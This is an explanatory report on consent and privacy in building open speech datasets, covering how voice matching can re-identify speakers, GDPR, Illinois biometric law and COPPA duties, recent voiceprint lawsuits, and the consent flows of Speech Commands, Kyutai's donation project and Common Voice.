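# Consent and privacy in collecting speech recordings for machine-learning datasets

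## What a voice recording reveals and how open speech datasets are made

A speech dataset is a collection of recorded speech, usually paired with transcripts, that developers use to train and test software for recognising, analysing or generating speech. Anyone may download, copy and train on an open speech dataset. Volunteers donate much of the material by reading words or sentences into a phone or laptop. But a voice can identify the speaker, and a recording is hard to withdraw once thousands of people have downloaded it. Dataset builders therefore have to decide beforehand what speakers will agree to and how much identifying information to release with the recordings.

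Demand for donated speech is growing because most languages have too little of it. CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that runs its own recording platform, says in its guide *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* that this shortage leaves around four billion people without access to speech recognition and conversational AI. In September 2026, a coalition of 60 initial signatories set a five-year goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation are taking part, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026).

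Open collections differ greatly in size. Google's Speech Commands, a set of single spoken words, has 105,829 recordings from 2,618 speakers (Warden, *Speech Commands*, 2018). Common Voice, run by the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages at its last full count, in December 2025 (Mozilla Common Voice, *Release live*, 2025). Version 26.0 added another 598 hours in June 2026 (Mozilla Common Voice, *Release live* for version 26.0). Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, ran a much smaller voice donation project from June 2025 to February 2026, which ended with 228 voices by Kyutai's own count.

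### What one recording carries

The words in a donated recording are often the least revealing part, because the collector chose them. A volunteer who reads out a sentence from Wikipedia discloses nothing by its meaning, but the sound of their voice can reveal a lot. Aalto University's *Security and privacy in speech technology*, a textbook chapter for engineering students, lists what speech can contain besides text: the speaker's identity, sex, body size, age, mood, and state of health, from flu and tiredness to Alzheimer's disease. Accent and manner of speaking add clues to where people grew up and which groups they belong to. None of these clues is conclusive, since a hoarse voice may come from an infection or from shouting at a football match, but the speaker cannot easily leave them out.

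Microphones also pick up the speaker's surroundings. Warden asked volunteers for Speech Commands to record alone with the door closed, so that nobody else's conversation would be recorded. Software can measure how a room affects a recording even when nobody else is there. In *filtered voice english v1.18 tag*, a table that a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face derived from Common Voice, one clip is tagged "quite noisy" and "very roomy sounding" and has an average pitch of about 196 hertz.

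A collector who asks no personal questions still learns some personal details from the recordings. Warden deliberately did not ask about gender or ethnicity. Common Voice makes such questions optional, and 78% of speakers in its English dataset left gender blank, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), though a listener could make a reasonable guess for many of them.

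### How software matches voices

Listeners can recognise the voices of people they know, and software can do something similar with voices it was not trained on. It does this by computing a speaker embedding from speech. The embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, computed so that lists from the same voice lie close together.

To make an embedding, the software first cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and measures how much energy each slice has in several dozen frequency bands. A neural network processes these measurements and pools the results over the whole recording into a list of numbers, which is the same length for a two-second clip as for a two-minute one. Its developers trained the network on recordings from thousands of labelled speakers, adjusting it until embeddings from the same person were close together and embeddings from different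 people were far apart, whatever words they spoke. No single number in the list stands for pitch or accent, because the information about the voice is spread across the whole list.

To compare two recordings, software compares their lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. For example, take toy embeddings of two numbers each, scaled to length one. The lists (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) score 0. Speaker verification software reports that two recordings come from the same speaker when their score passes a threshold chosen by its operator.

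The choice of threshold trades one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of recordings in which both come from the same speaker, and 1,000 pairs from different speakers, and tries out three thresholds:

| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs missed | Different-speaker pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 100 (2%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| 0.6 | 5 of 100 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
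| 0.7 | 15 of 100 (15%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |

At 0.6 the two error rates are both 5%, so the system's equal error rate (EER) is 5%. A perfect system would have an EER of 0%, and random guessing would give 50%. People trying to protect speakers therefore want a high EER.

A 5% EER is much more useful for finding a particular person when there are few candidates. The English part of Common Voice 25.0 has 99,724 speakers. An attacker who compared a known voice with one clip from each of them, at the threshold in the example, would get about 5,000 false matches. The same release includes a dataset in Mbum, a language of Cameroon, for which Mozilla Common Voice reports 10 hours of speech from seven speakers. The same comparison there would produce fewer than one false match on average. The attacker would also have far more speech from each Mbum speaker, about 86 minutes on average, compared with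 a little over two minutes from each English speaker.

The figure of 5,000 overstates the protection, though, because an attacker need not treat all matches equally and can simply choose the one with the highest score. The chance that this match is the right speaker is called linkability. An attacker can also use side information that accompanies a recording, such as age or region, to narrow the pool first, possibly to a single record, which is known as singling out. Aalto University illustrates the effect of pool size with an everyday example: your partner recognises you from a "Hello" on the phone, but might well fail to pick that "Hello" out of 10,000 samples.

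A match also connects a recording only to another recording, so the speaker's name has to come from somewhere else, such as a podcast or video in which they speak under their own name. The risk is therefore hard to assess at the time of release, since the second recording may not exist yet. Aalto University asks whether a recording of an unknown person becomes identifiable if that person later becomes famous, and reports no agreed answer.

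### The path of a donated recording

Warden described nearly every step of making the Speech Commands dataset. He recruited volunteers through appeals on social media and paid crowd workers for a smaller share of the recordings. Privacy and security concerns made people reluctant to install an app, so he used a website. Its opening page explained the project and asked visitors to click "I Agree", and only those who did could reach the recording page.

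Recording took about six minutes. The site showed a random word and recorded for a second and a half, then repeated this for a total of 135 recordings. The clips stayed on the volunteer's device until the volunteer had a chance to review them and chose to upload them.

After collecting the recordings, Warden deleted files that were too small or too quiet to contain a usable word, then paid crowd workers to type what they heard in each remaining clip and threw out clips where the answer did not match the expected word. In Common Voice, other volunteers vote on whether a recording matches its sentence. At Kyutai, 146 of 374 donations did not pass verification. When projects check recordings by ear, strangers hear the voices before the dataset is public.

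Labelling pairs each clip with its text and, usually, a speaker identifier, a code that shows which recordings come from the same speaker. The identifier lets developers test a system on voices that were not in its training data. Warden used the random code that his site created for each visit, and replaced it with a shorter code before release. Common Voice adds age, gender and accent if the speaker chose to give them.

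The collector releases the dataset by putting an archive of it online under a licence. Common Voice repeats the whole cycle and publishes a new version every three months, as Mozilla Common Voice explains to prospective donors. Users download the recordings, train models on them, cut them up, clean them, measure them and sometimes post the results. The Hugging Face table of pitch and room sound was made this way, and it keeps the original Common Voice file names, so anyone with the original dataset can join the two. Since October 2025 Mozilla has offered Common Voice only through its own platform, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *common voice 17 0*, a notice in an otherwise empty Hugging Face repository. This limits the official supply but doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

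### Who takes part, and what they want

Some speakers take part because they want speech technology to work in their language or accent, some like to help research, and crowd workers want the pay. Most don't want their voice used in ways they would find unpleasant. That concern is reasonable, since Kyutai's speech generator can base a voice on a ten-second sample. To prevent abuse, Kyutai (2025) withheld the component that copies new voices. In its *Privacy Policy*, however, Kyutai tells donors that it has limited control over what others do with an open dataset, and that people who fear harmful imitation of their voice should not consent to its release.

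The collector wants many different speakers, few obstacles and a clear right to pass the recordings on. People who train on the data want even fewer obstacles. Warden chose terms that company lawyers already knew and let anyone download without registering, so that a tutorial script could fetch the data automatically. This worked well for users, but it left no registration list of people to contact if a speaker changed their mind. Mozilla does keep a list of downloaders for that purpose, according to *MCV (Common Voice)*, its self-reported entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry of open projects.

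Sometimes a separate host stores the dataset and handles downloads. Mozilla Data Collective, the platform that now carries Common Voice, hosted more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations in May 2026. Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced a feature that lets uploaders vet each person who asks for access. Such a host wants to attract data owners who would never put their recordings on an open server, and enough users to make the effort worthwhile.

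Collecting donated speech is slow. Scraping, the automated copying of recordings that people posted online for other reasons, is much faster. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, likely without the speakers' consent, according to a Mozilla speaker in Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*. Companies can also collect speech through their own products. A phone or smart speaker listens locally for its trigger phrase, then sends what follows to a server, where the operator may be able to keep it. These recordings capture how people really talk at home, which makes them valuable for training but also much more intimate than read sentences, and they may include visitors who never agreed to be recorded. The great advantage of donation is that collectors can ask speakers first, but the resulting recordings are public, whereas a company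 can keep its product recordings private.

### Consent, licences and anonymity

Consent is the speaker's agreement to what the collector will do with the voice. A licence is the rights holder's permission to people who download the recordings, and it deals mainly with copyright. Speakers in Speech Commands consented by clicking "I Agree", and the archive came with the Creative Commons licence CC BY, which allows any reuse with credit. In Kyutai's project, donors tick consent boxes, as Kyutai's *Terms of Use* sets out, and the public then receives the voices under CC0, which waives copyright as far as the law permits.

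A CC0 license and a speaker's consent cannot substitute for each other. Someone could release stolen recordings under CC0, so the label is not evidence that any speaker agreed. A speaker who consents to a university study has not necessarily consented to publication of the recording. Kyutai promises to delete a voice from its released datasets if the donor asks, but CC0 cannot be revoked, so copyright does not prevent anyone who already has a copy from keeping it.

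People also confuse two kinds of data without names. Pseudonymised data can still be tied to a person using additional information, while anonymised data can no longer be tied to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used (the legal definitions are worded differently). Common Voice replaces each user's account code with a scrambled one before release. Mozilla keeps the email addresses of people who made accounts, linked to their contributions, but does not distribute them. The data is pseudonymised because Mozilla can still use this information to tie recordings to people.

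Even if a collector destroys the email addresses, the voice is still in the file, and another recording of the same person can serve as the further information needed to identify them. The terms of Common Voice forbid users to try to determine who the speakers are, which implies that identification is possible. Effect AI (2026), which published a set of English sentences read by workers on its platform, states in one datasheet that the speakers gave informed consent, that the licence is CC0 and that the data contain no personally identifiable information. Consent and an open licence do not make the last claim true. If the claim means only that the data contain no names or addresses, it can be true even though a colleague would recognise the speaker at once. To make the recordings themselves anonymous, a collector would have to change the sound. Voice anonymisation aims to do this by altering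 a recording so that the words remain but the speaker is hard to recognise.

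## What the law asks of anyone who collects voices

Privacy law still applies to recordings stripped of names if someone could still identify the speakers. Two laws matter most to voice donation projects. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers Kyutai, which works in Paris, and collectors elsewhere who offer a service to people in the EU, such as a recording website aimed at them. Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) is much narrower, but it expressly covers voiceprints and lets individuals sue. US courts handled several suits under it over voices and AI in 2026.

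### When a recording is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People are identifiable if someone can pick them out directly or indirectly, for example by a number, an online identifier or a physical characteristic. Common Voice recordings are personal data in Mozilla's hands because Mozilla keeps email addresses. Speech Commands has only a random code for each visit, so there is a better argument that its recordings fall outside the definition. Relying on that argument would be risky, though, because a voice is itself a physical characteristic.

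Whoever decides why and how to process personal data is the "controller" and has most of the legal duties. A controller needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to process the data. It must also tell people what it does with their data, keep the data secure and answer requests for access or deletion. Regulators can impose fines for serious breaches of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

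Under the GDPR, personal data is biometric when it results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. A speaker embedding fits this definition much better than a stored sound file, because it is made to tell voices apart, while recording and compression do nothing to pick out the speaker. Under the regulation's preamble, photographs likewise count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification.

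Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless an exception applies. For a donation project, the obvious exception is explicit consent. A laboratory that trains a speech recogniser on donated clips does not have that purpose, but someone who runs the same clips through speaker verification to find out who recorded them does. The case is less clear for a collector who compares embeddings to catch one donor posing as two.

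The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, read the definition of biometric data more broadly in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, calling voice data inherently biometric. But it required an Article 9 exception only where a company processes the voice to identify the speaker, or where the data is sensitive for some other reason.

Recordings often fall under Article 9 for another reason, because it also covers data about health and ethnic origin. A set of recordings from people with Parkinson's disease therefore needs an exception whether or not anyone computes an embedding. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that data can fall under Article 9 even if it reveals sensitive facts only by inference. Taken literally, that could cover a great deal of ordinary speech, because so much can be inferred from a voice. Asking for explicit consent from the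 start is safer and requires only one more tick box.

### What makes consent valid in the EU

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent explain these conditions in detail, and most are easy to apply to a recording website.

Consent is freely given if the speaker can refuse without suffering for it. A volunteer on a recording website can close the tab, but an employee whose manager asks for a recording may feel unable to refuse. The Board considers consent from employees problematic in most cases. The same worry applies when teachers ask pupils for recordings. Collectors may pay speakers, but they must be able to show that the speakers still had a real choice.

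Consent must be specific, so the collector has to state each purpose and let people accept some and refuse others. "Improving technology" is too vague a purpose. Someone may be willing to let a university train a recogniser on their voice but not want the recording on the internet, so a project that does both should ask about each. The preamble gives scientific researchers some room to ask for consent to an area of research when they cannot yet name every use, though the Board reads this narrowly.

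For consent to be informed, speakers must be told at least who is collecting the data, for what purpose, what kind of data it is and that they can withdraw. A project that mentions public release only in a linked policy risks making the consent invalid, because release is the fact most likely to change a speaker's mind.

Consent is unambiguous if the speaker gives it through a deliberate act, as in the opt-in consent used throughout these projects. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The "I Agree" button in Speech Commands would probably meet this condition, but whether the consent was also informed depends on the text above the button. Explicit consent requires an express statement about the sensitive use, such as a separate box beside a sentence saying that software may analyse the voice to recognise the speaker.

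The controller must be able to prove that each speaker consented. A project without accounts cannot produce a signed form from a named person, but the Board does not expect it to collect names just for that purpose. A website can keep a record of the session in which the speaker agreed, a copy of the text shown on the screen, and a description of the consent steps at that time. A session identifier is enough to link the recordings to that record. Speakers must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, which is much harder to honour once a dataset is public.

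Anyone who downloads an openly released dataset and decides what to do with the recordings becomes a controller too, and needs their own legal ground. The Board's guidelines allow other controllers to rely on the speaker's original consent only if the collector named them when asking for it, which is impossible when anyone may download the dataset. Most downloaders subject to the GDPR will therefore have to rely on another ground, usually "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own aims against the speakers' interests and rights. That ground does not lift the ban on processing biometric data to identify people, so a company that wanted to identify the speakers in an open dataset would find it much harder to justify doing so.

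### When a recording stops being personal data

Anonymised data falls outside the GDPR, which gives anyone publishing a dataset a strong reason to anonymise it. The regulation's preamble says to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, whether by the controller or by anyone else. That depends on cost, time and the available technology, including how the technology is developing. In 2014 the European Data Protection Board's predecessor listed three risks to check: whether someone can single out a person's record, link records about the same person, or infer facts about the person. Replacing names with codes may leave all three risks in place, and numerical tests can measure some of the remaining risk.

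The problem is harder when one organisation holds the key to the codes and another holds only the coded data. The EU Court of Justice considered such a case, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. People complained that the SRB's privacy notice did not mention Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB went to court.

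The Court held that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. For Deloitte, they were personal data only if it had reasonable means to work out who wrote them, for example by checking them against other information. However, the SRB's duty to tell people about recipients arose when it collected the comments, and depended on whether the SRB itself could identify who wrote them. It therefore had to mention Deloitte, even though Deloitte would see only codes. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way.

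This is of limited help to voice collectors. Deloitte received written comments, which usually reveal little about who wrote them, while anyone who downloads a speech dataset receives the voice itself and needs no key to match it. The Court also repeated an earlier holding that when an organisation passes data to people who have the means to identify someone, the data can become personal for them and, indirectly, for the organisation. A public release passes the recordings to everyone, including those with the best speaker recognition. A collector who shares a dataset with one vetted laboratory under a contract forbidding re-identification has a much better argument. In either case, the collector should tell speakers who will get the recordings, even if those recipients will never learn a name.

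In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the draft, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, and would not become so merely because a later recipient might have such means. The second part would matter a lot for open datasets, because a publisher without the speakers' names could argue that downloaders' ability to identify them is irrelevant. The Board and the EDPS urged lawmakers in February 2026 to drop the change, arguing that it went well beyond the Court's rulings. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, and they can rewrite it first, so collectors still have to work with the current definition.

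### What the Illinois act requires

The Illinois act applies to private entities, which include individuals and associations as well as companies, so being small does not exempt a nonprofit or a hobbyist. State and local government agencies are exempt. The act lists voiceprints as "biometric identifiers", along with fingerprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, but does not define "voiceprint".

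Before collecting a voiceprint, an entity must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose and for how long. It must then obtain a written release. Since an amendment in 2024, the person can sign the release electronically, using any electronic sound, symbol or process they adopt with the intent to sign. A tick box can therefore work, and presumably so can a recording of the speaker saying "I agree".

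The act's other duties are hard to meet with an open dataset. An entity holding voiceprints must publish a policy for destroying them once the original purpose is satisfied, or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first. A collector can follow that schedule for its own copy, but not for copies others have downloaded. It also needs a person's consent to disclose their voiceprint, with a few exceptions such as a court order. The act forbids selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from voiceprints, even with consent, so a free dataset looks safer on this point than a paid one.

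A person who wins in court can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher, plus legal fees. Before 2024, the Illinois Supreme Court had held that each scan of the same person could be a separate violation, so one six-minute Speech Commands session of 135 recordings might have led to a claim for $135,000 if the recordings were voiceprints. The 2024 amendment allows at most one recovery for repeated collection from the same person by the same method. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois applied the amendment to older pending cases, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* that the federal court was predicting how the Illinois Supreme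 Court would rule, so the Illinois court could still disagree.

Damages can still be large. A project that negligently collected voiceprints from 500 people in Illinois would face $500,000 for the missing releases, or $2.5 million if a court found it reckless. Plaintiffs suing Meta argue that each person can recover separately for each duty broken, which would multiply those sums by five for a project that broke five duties. The cap on repeated disclosure is also weaker than the cap on repeated collection, because it covers only disclosures "to the same recipient". A speaker could therefore argue that disclosure to each new downloader is another violation.

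### A recording or a voiceprint?

Most donation projects never compute an embedding, so whether the Illinois act applies to them depends on whether a plain recording can count as a voiceprint. The leading case on that is *Delgado v. Meta*. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued Meta in 2023 in federal court in the Northern District of California over recordings from her use of voice messages, dictation and audio calls on Facebook and Messenger. Judge Susan Illston let the main claim proceed in 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision*, she relied partly on a Meta patent for identifying users by voice and partly on a privacy notice that mentioned "voice recordings which may be used to identify you". She also refused to apply California law instead, because this would have meant a "complete negation" of Illinois's protections, as Courthouse News reported.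 A collector in another state therefore cannot count on its own state's law applying.

Meta then asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. Illston refused in May 2026 and unsealed the decision on June 25, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). She found a genuine dispute over whether Meta could identify Delgado from her recordings, but did not find that Meta had broken the law.

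Meta argued that the act does not cover "mere voice recordings", that it never used Delgado's recordings to identify her, and that it never asked her to enrol her voice under her name, as a bank does for a voice login. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, quotes Judge Illston's answer that even if Meta did not identify Delgado, "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had produced evidence that Meta's systems could link recordings to accounts and match users by probability. Illston held that this could be enough without enrolment, but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

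Both sides rely on *Zellmer v. Meta*, a 2024 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states. The court held that the act did not cover "face signatures", strings of numbers that Facebook computed from photographs, because they could not identify anyone. Delgado reads this to mean that the act covers any data that could identify someone, whatever the company does with it. According to a 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta replies that even under that reading the act does not cover the recordings, because its technology would have to use them to create other data, and only that other data could identify anyone.

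I find Meta's argument about conversion stronger than its argument about use. The act defines "biometric information" as information "used to identify an individual", but the definition of "biometric identifier", which includes voiceprints, omits those words. That suggests the legislature did not require that a voiceprint actually be used to identify someone. On conversion, the act excludes photographs but covers scans of face geometry, so the legislature plainly distinguished a raw image from the measurements taken from it. The same difference exists between a recording and an embedding. Delgado's side could answer that the legislature excluded photographs by name but not recordings.

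Anyone can now download speaker recognition software, so under a broad capability test, a collection of old voicemails could count as voiceprints if its owner knew who had left them. Meta raised the conversion question again when it asked for an immediate appeal, according to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). Illston denied the request in July, saying that *Zellmer* had already settled the legal standard, MLex reported in *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). The appeals court may still take up the question after a final judgment.

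For now, a dataset builder's legal position depends heavily on what it stores alongside the recordings. A project that stores them with email addresses looks more like Meta than a project that stores them with only session identifiers. Asking Illinois speakers for a written release costs little compared with litigating whether that difference matters.

Another judge in the same California court, Charles Breyer, dismissed a different suit against Meta on September 15, 2026. Nicholas Robinson, a California resident, claimed that Meta had broken an anti-hacking law by taking his voiceprint during a Messenger call. Breyer ruled that Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). This does not mean that terms of service satisfy the Illinois act, because Robinson's claim depended on whether he had authorised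 what Meta did, and the act also requires specific written disclosures beforehand. Agreement buried in general terms would also fit the GDPR's conditions poorly.

### The suits over training data

In May 2026 a group of Illinois broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine related suits in federal court in Chicago. The defendants are Amazon, Adobe, Google and its parent Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Samsung, Meta, Nvidia and the speech generation company ElevenLabs, as Capitol News Illinois reported. None of the plaintiffs had donated their voice to a dataset. They say the companies took publicly available recordings, extracted voiceprints from them and used them to train AI, without giving notice or getting a written release.

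*Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), published by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Loevy & Loevy, goes further than *Delgado*. It alleges that training itself extracted the voiceprints, and that they are now stored in the parameters of Meta's speech models, where nobody can delete them on request. The plaintiffs therefore want the court to order Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the data. They also argue that Meta knew how to ask for permission, because it signed contracts with celebrities such as Judi Dench before using their voices. The technical claim is the weak point, because training on a voice does not by itself show that a model stores anything that could identify that voice. The plaintiffs will need evidence that these models do.

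The plaintiffs will also have to show that the companies used their recordings. Apple's lawyers argue that they "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). This defence works best for a company that keeps its training data secret. Companies that use open datasets are easier to hold to account and to sue, because anyone can check whether a clip is in the dataset, and a company that lists Common Voice among its sources has admitted to using those recordings.

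The cases are at an early stage. Google and Meta moved to dismiss the claims against them in late July, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In August the nine suits were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to take them all. The allegations were still unproven on October 20, when Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, advised organisations to keep records of how each voice entered, moved through and left their systems. Independent musicians have brought similar claims against Google and the music generators Suno and Udio, and in June Google asked the court to dismiss the musicians' suit against it.

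In a separate Illinois case, a state court has allowed users of Apple's Siri assistant to sue as a group. Mondaq's *Illinois State Court Grants Certification of BIPA Class* puts the number of potential claimants in the millions. At $1,000 each, a million claimants would be owed $1 billion.

People can also sue over a voice without relying on biometric law. David Greene, a former host on the US network NPR, is suing Google in California over an AI voice in its NotebookLM product, and the judge rejected Google's request to throw the case out at the start (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Collectors who record conversations must also consider wiretap law. California requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation, so a donor who records a family dinner there can't consent for the other people at the table. A woman who phoned a California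 restaurant is suing the company behind its AI voice agent. She heard that the call would be recorded, but says nobody told her that another company would use it to improve its AI (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*).

### Children's voices

Speech recognisers often perform poorly on children's speech, which is a good reason to collect it, but the rules are stricter. Under the GDPR, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though member states may set that age as low as 13. The collector must make reasonable efforts to check that the authorisation comes from a parent. The Illinois act lets a "legally authorized representative" receive the notice and sign the release.

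The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers commercial online services that are directed at children under 13 or whose operators know they are collecting data from children that young. Under its rules, a recording of a child's voice is personal information even if nobody extracts a voiceprint, so the dispute in *Delgado* does not arise. The operator needs verifiable consent from a parent before collecting a recording, with a narrow exception for audio that it uses only in place of typing and deletes immediately. Amendments that took full effect in April 2026 added voiceprints to the definition of personal information and generally require separate parental consent before an operator discloses a child's data to others. Many nonprofits fall outside COPPA, but a parent's permission is still a sensible minimum for them, because a young child cannot judge what it means to publish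 a recording permanently and may object to it years later.

### What a collector must be able to show

| | GDPR | Illinois act | COPPA (under 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Someone has reasonable means to identify the speaker | The data is a voiceprint; courts have not settled when a recording qualifies | A covered service collects a child's voice |
| Agreement | A record of a free, specific, informed and deliberate choice, or another legal ground; explicit consent for sensitive uses | A written release, which may be electronic | Verifiable consent from a parent, with narrow exceptions |
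| What people learned beforehand | Who collects, why, what data, who receives it, how long it is kept, and the right to withdraw | In writing: that collection is happening, its specific purpose and its length | Notice to the parent of what the service collects, uses and discloses |
| Keeping and deleting | No longer than the purpose requires, and a way to handle withdrawal | A public policy: destruction when the purpose is met or within three years of last contact, whichever is sooner | A written retention policy, with no indefinite storage |
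| Passing recordings on | A legal ground for the release; each downloader needs its own | Consent to disclosure, and no profit from voiceprints | Separate parental consent, unless disclosure is integral to the service |

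## Asking speakers for consent

A consent flow is the series of screens a speaker goes through before a recording leaves their device. The law sets the conditions for valid consent, but the collector must decide what to explain on each screen, what to keep as proof and what happens to people who refuse. These choices were quite different in Speech Commands, Kyutai's project and Common Voice.

### Speech Commands

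Warden wanted the opening page of the Speech Commands site to secure the right to redistribute the recordings and to make sure that people understood what the site was doing. When a visitor clicked "I Agree", the site recorded the agreement in a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser keeps and sends back with later requests. The recording page appeared only if the browser had that cookie, so nobody could bypass the agreement by following a direct link.

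Visitors also had to let the site use their microphone. Warden first tested the site at the kind of web address that malicious actors could easily create. After someone pointed out that this taught people to trust such addresses with their microphones, he moved the site to a known domain controlled by Google. Speakers consent to being recorded by a particular organisation, and the address is the easiest way for them to check which one.

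Warden asked speakers to record alone behind a closed door and let them pause at any point. The clips stayed on each speaker's device until the speaker had reviewed them and chosen to upload them, so Warden received no recordings from anyone who changed their mind before then.

Each upload also needed a token, a secret value that the site issued and the browser had to send back. Such tokens stop other websites from sending files through a visitor's browser, and Warden used them to accept only audio recorded on his site by people who had agreed. They don't show whose voice is in the clip. Someone could click "I Agree" and play another person's voice into the microphone, though there was little reason to do that with a list of single words.

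Warden did not ask speakers to sign in or give demographic details, because he wanted to avoid holding personal information that he would have to protect. He does not mention warning them that software might match or imitate their voices.

### Kyutai's voice donation project

According to Kyutai's *Unmute Voice Donation Project Privacy Policy*, donors give an email address before they record. To take part, they must then consent to at least one of two uses: training the speech generators that Kyutai provides to the public, and publishing the recording in an open dataset with a speaker embedding. Kyutai assures people who refuse both that this will have no consequences for them.

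Kyutai admits that it has limited control over an open dataset and warns donors plainly that others may make their voice say things they never said. If anything, the warning is too mild, because it presents imitation as something that some users might do. Kyutai (2025) asked for donations to provide "a starting set of voices to choose from" in its speech generator, and the donated voices are now in its public collection, where anyone can pick one, type a sentence and hear it in the donor's voice. Kyutai does explain further down in the policy that speech generators will use the embeddings to reproduce voices faithfully, but that explanation should be next to the tick box.

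The same appeal asked for an "anonymous recording of your voice", which is misleading. Kyutai keeps an email address with the recording, and a friend of the donor could recognise the published voice even without the address.

Donors also read random verification sentences, and Kyutai checks that the voice matches the one in the donation. Someone who wanted to donate a podcast clip would need the podcaster to read those sentences too. The sentences have to be random because a thief could reuse a recording of the speaker reading a fixed one. The check stops careless or casual misuse, but voice cloning weakens it, since a cloning tool could generate the sentences from a short sample of someone's voice.

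Kyutai relies on its legitimate interests for this check and keeps the sentences for 15 years. If software makes the comparison, explicit consent would be a safer legal ground, because confirming a person's identity from their voice comes close to what the GDPR restricts. Kyutai says it makes no automated decisions, which suggests a person makes the final decision. Its published totals do not show how many donations failed because the voices differed.

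Kyutai's *Unmute Voice Donation Project Terms of Use* (2025) requires donors to be at least 18 and forbids them to mention names, addresses or life experiences in the recording. The terms also undermine the tick boxes, because anyone who submits a recording grants Kyutai a perpetual licence both to publish it and to use it in its models, whichever box they ticked. A lawyer could reconcile the two documents by arguing that the licence covers copyright while the consent covers personal data, but volunteers should be able to understand what they agreed to without legal help. Kyutai could fix this by making each part of the licence apply only if the donor ticks the matching box.

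### Common Voice

Common Voice asks speakers for the least before recording starts. Visitors press a microphone button, read a sentence aloud and go on to the next. They can re-record a sentence, or cancel before submitting. The agreement on the recording page reads "By using Common Voice, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Notice", with links to both documents (Mozilla, 2026).

A submit button with a sentence about terms is a weaker form of consent than a button that says "I Agree". The European Data Protection Board does not accept that people consent just by continuing to use a service. Pressing a submit button is a deliberate act, but the sentence about terms does not mention publication, so it means little unless the donor has followed the links or read about the project elsewhere on the site. Mozilla's general explanation of Common Voice is clear enough, since it describes a public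 dataset that people can use to train machine learning models.

Donors don't need an account. According to Mozilla's support site, those who want one must provide a username, email address and password, and can add details such as age, sex and accent. Mozilla Foundation says it asks for these optional details to find out which groups of speakers are missing. This is a good reason to ask, but the prompt on the recording page mentions only that the details help developers build more inclusive technology, not that they also make it easier to single a speaker out.

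The account page does better. Under the heading "What's Public?", Mozilla's *Why Common Voice?* has a short list of what Mozilla will and won't publish. Mozilla won't publish the donor's email address, but will publish the number of their recordings and the languages they contribute to. Age, gender and accent won't appear on the donor's profile, but will accompany the clips in the dataset. Few people will misunderstand this list, but a donor could still miss the risk of re-identification, because the rule against identifying speakers is on the download page, which donors have no reason to visit.

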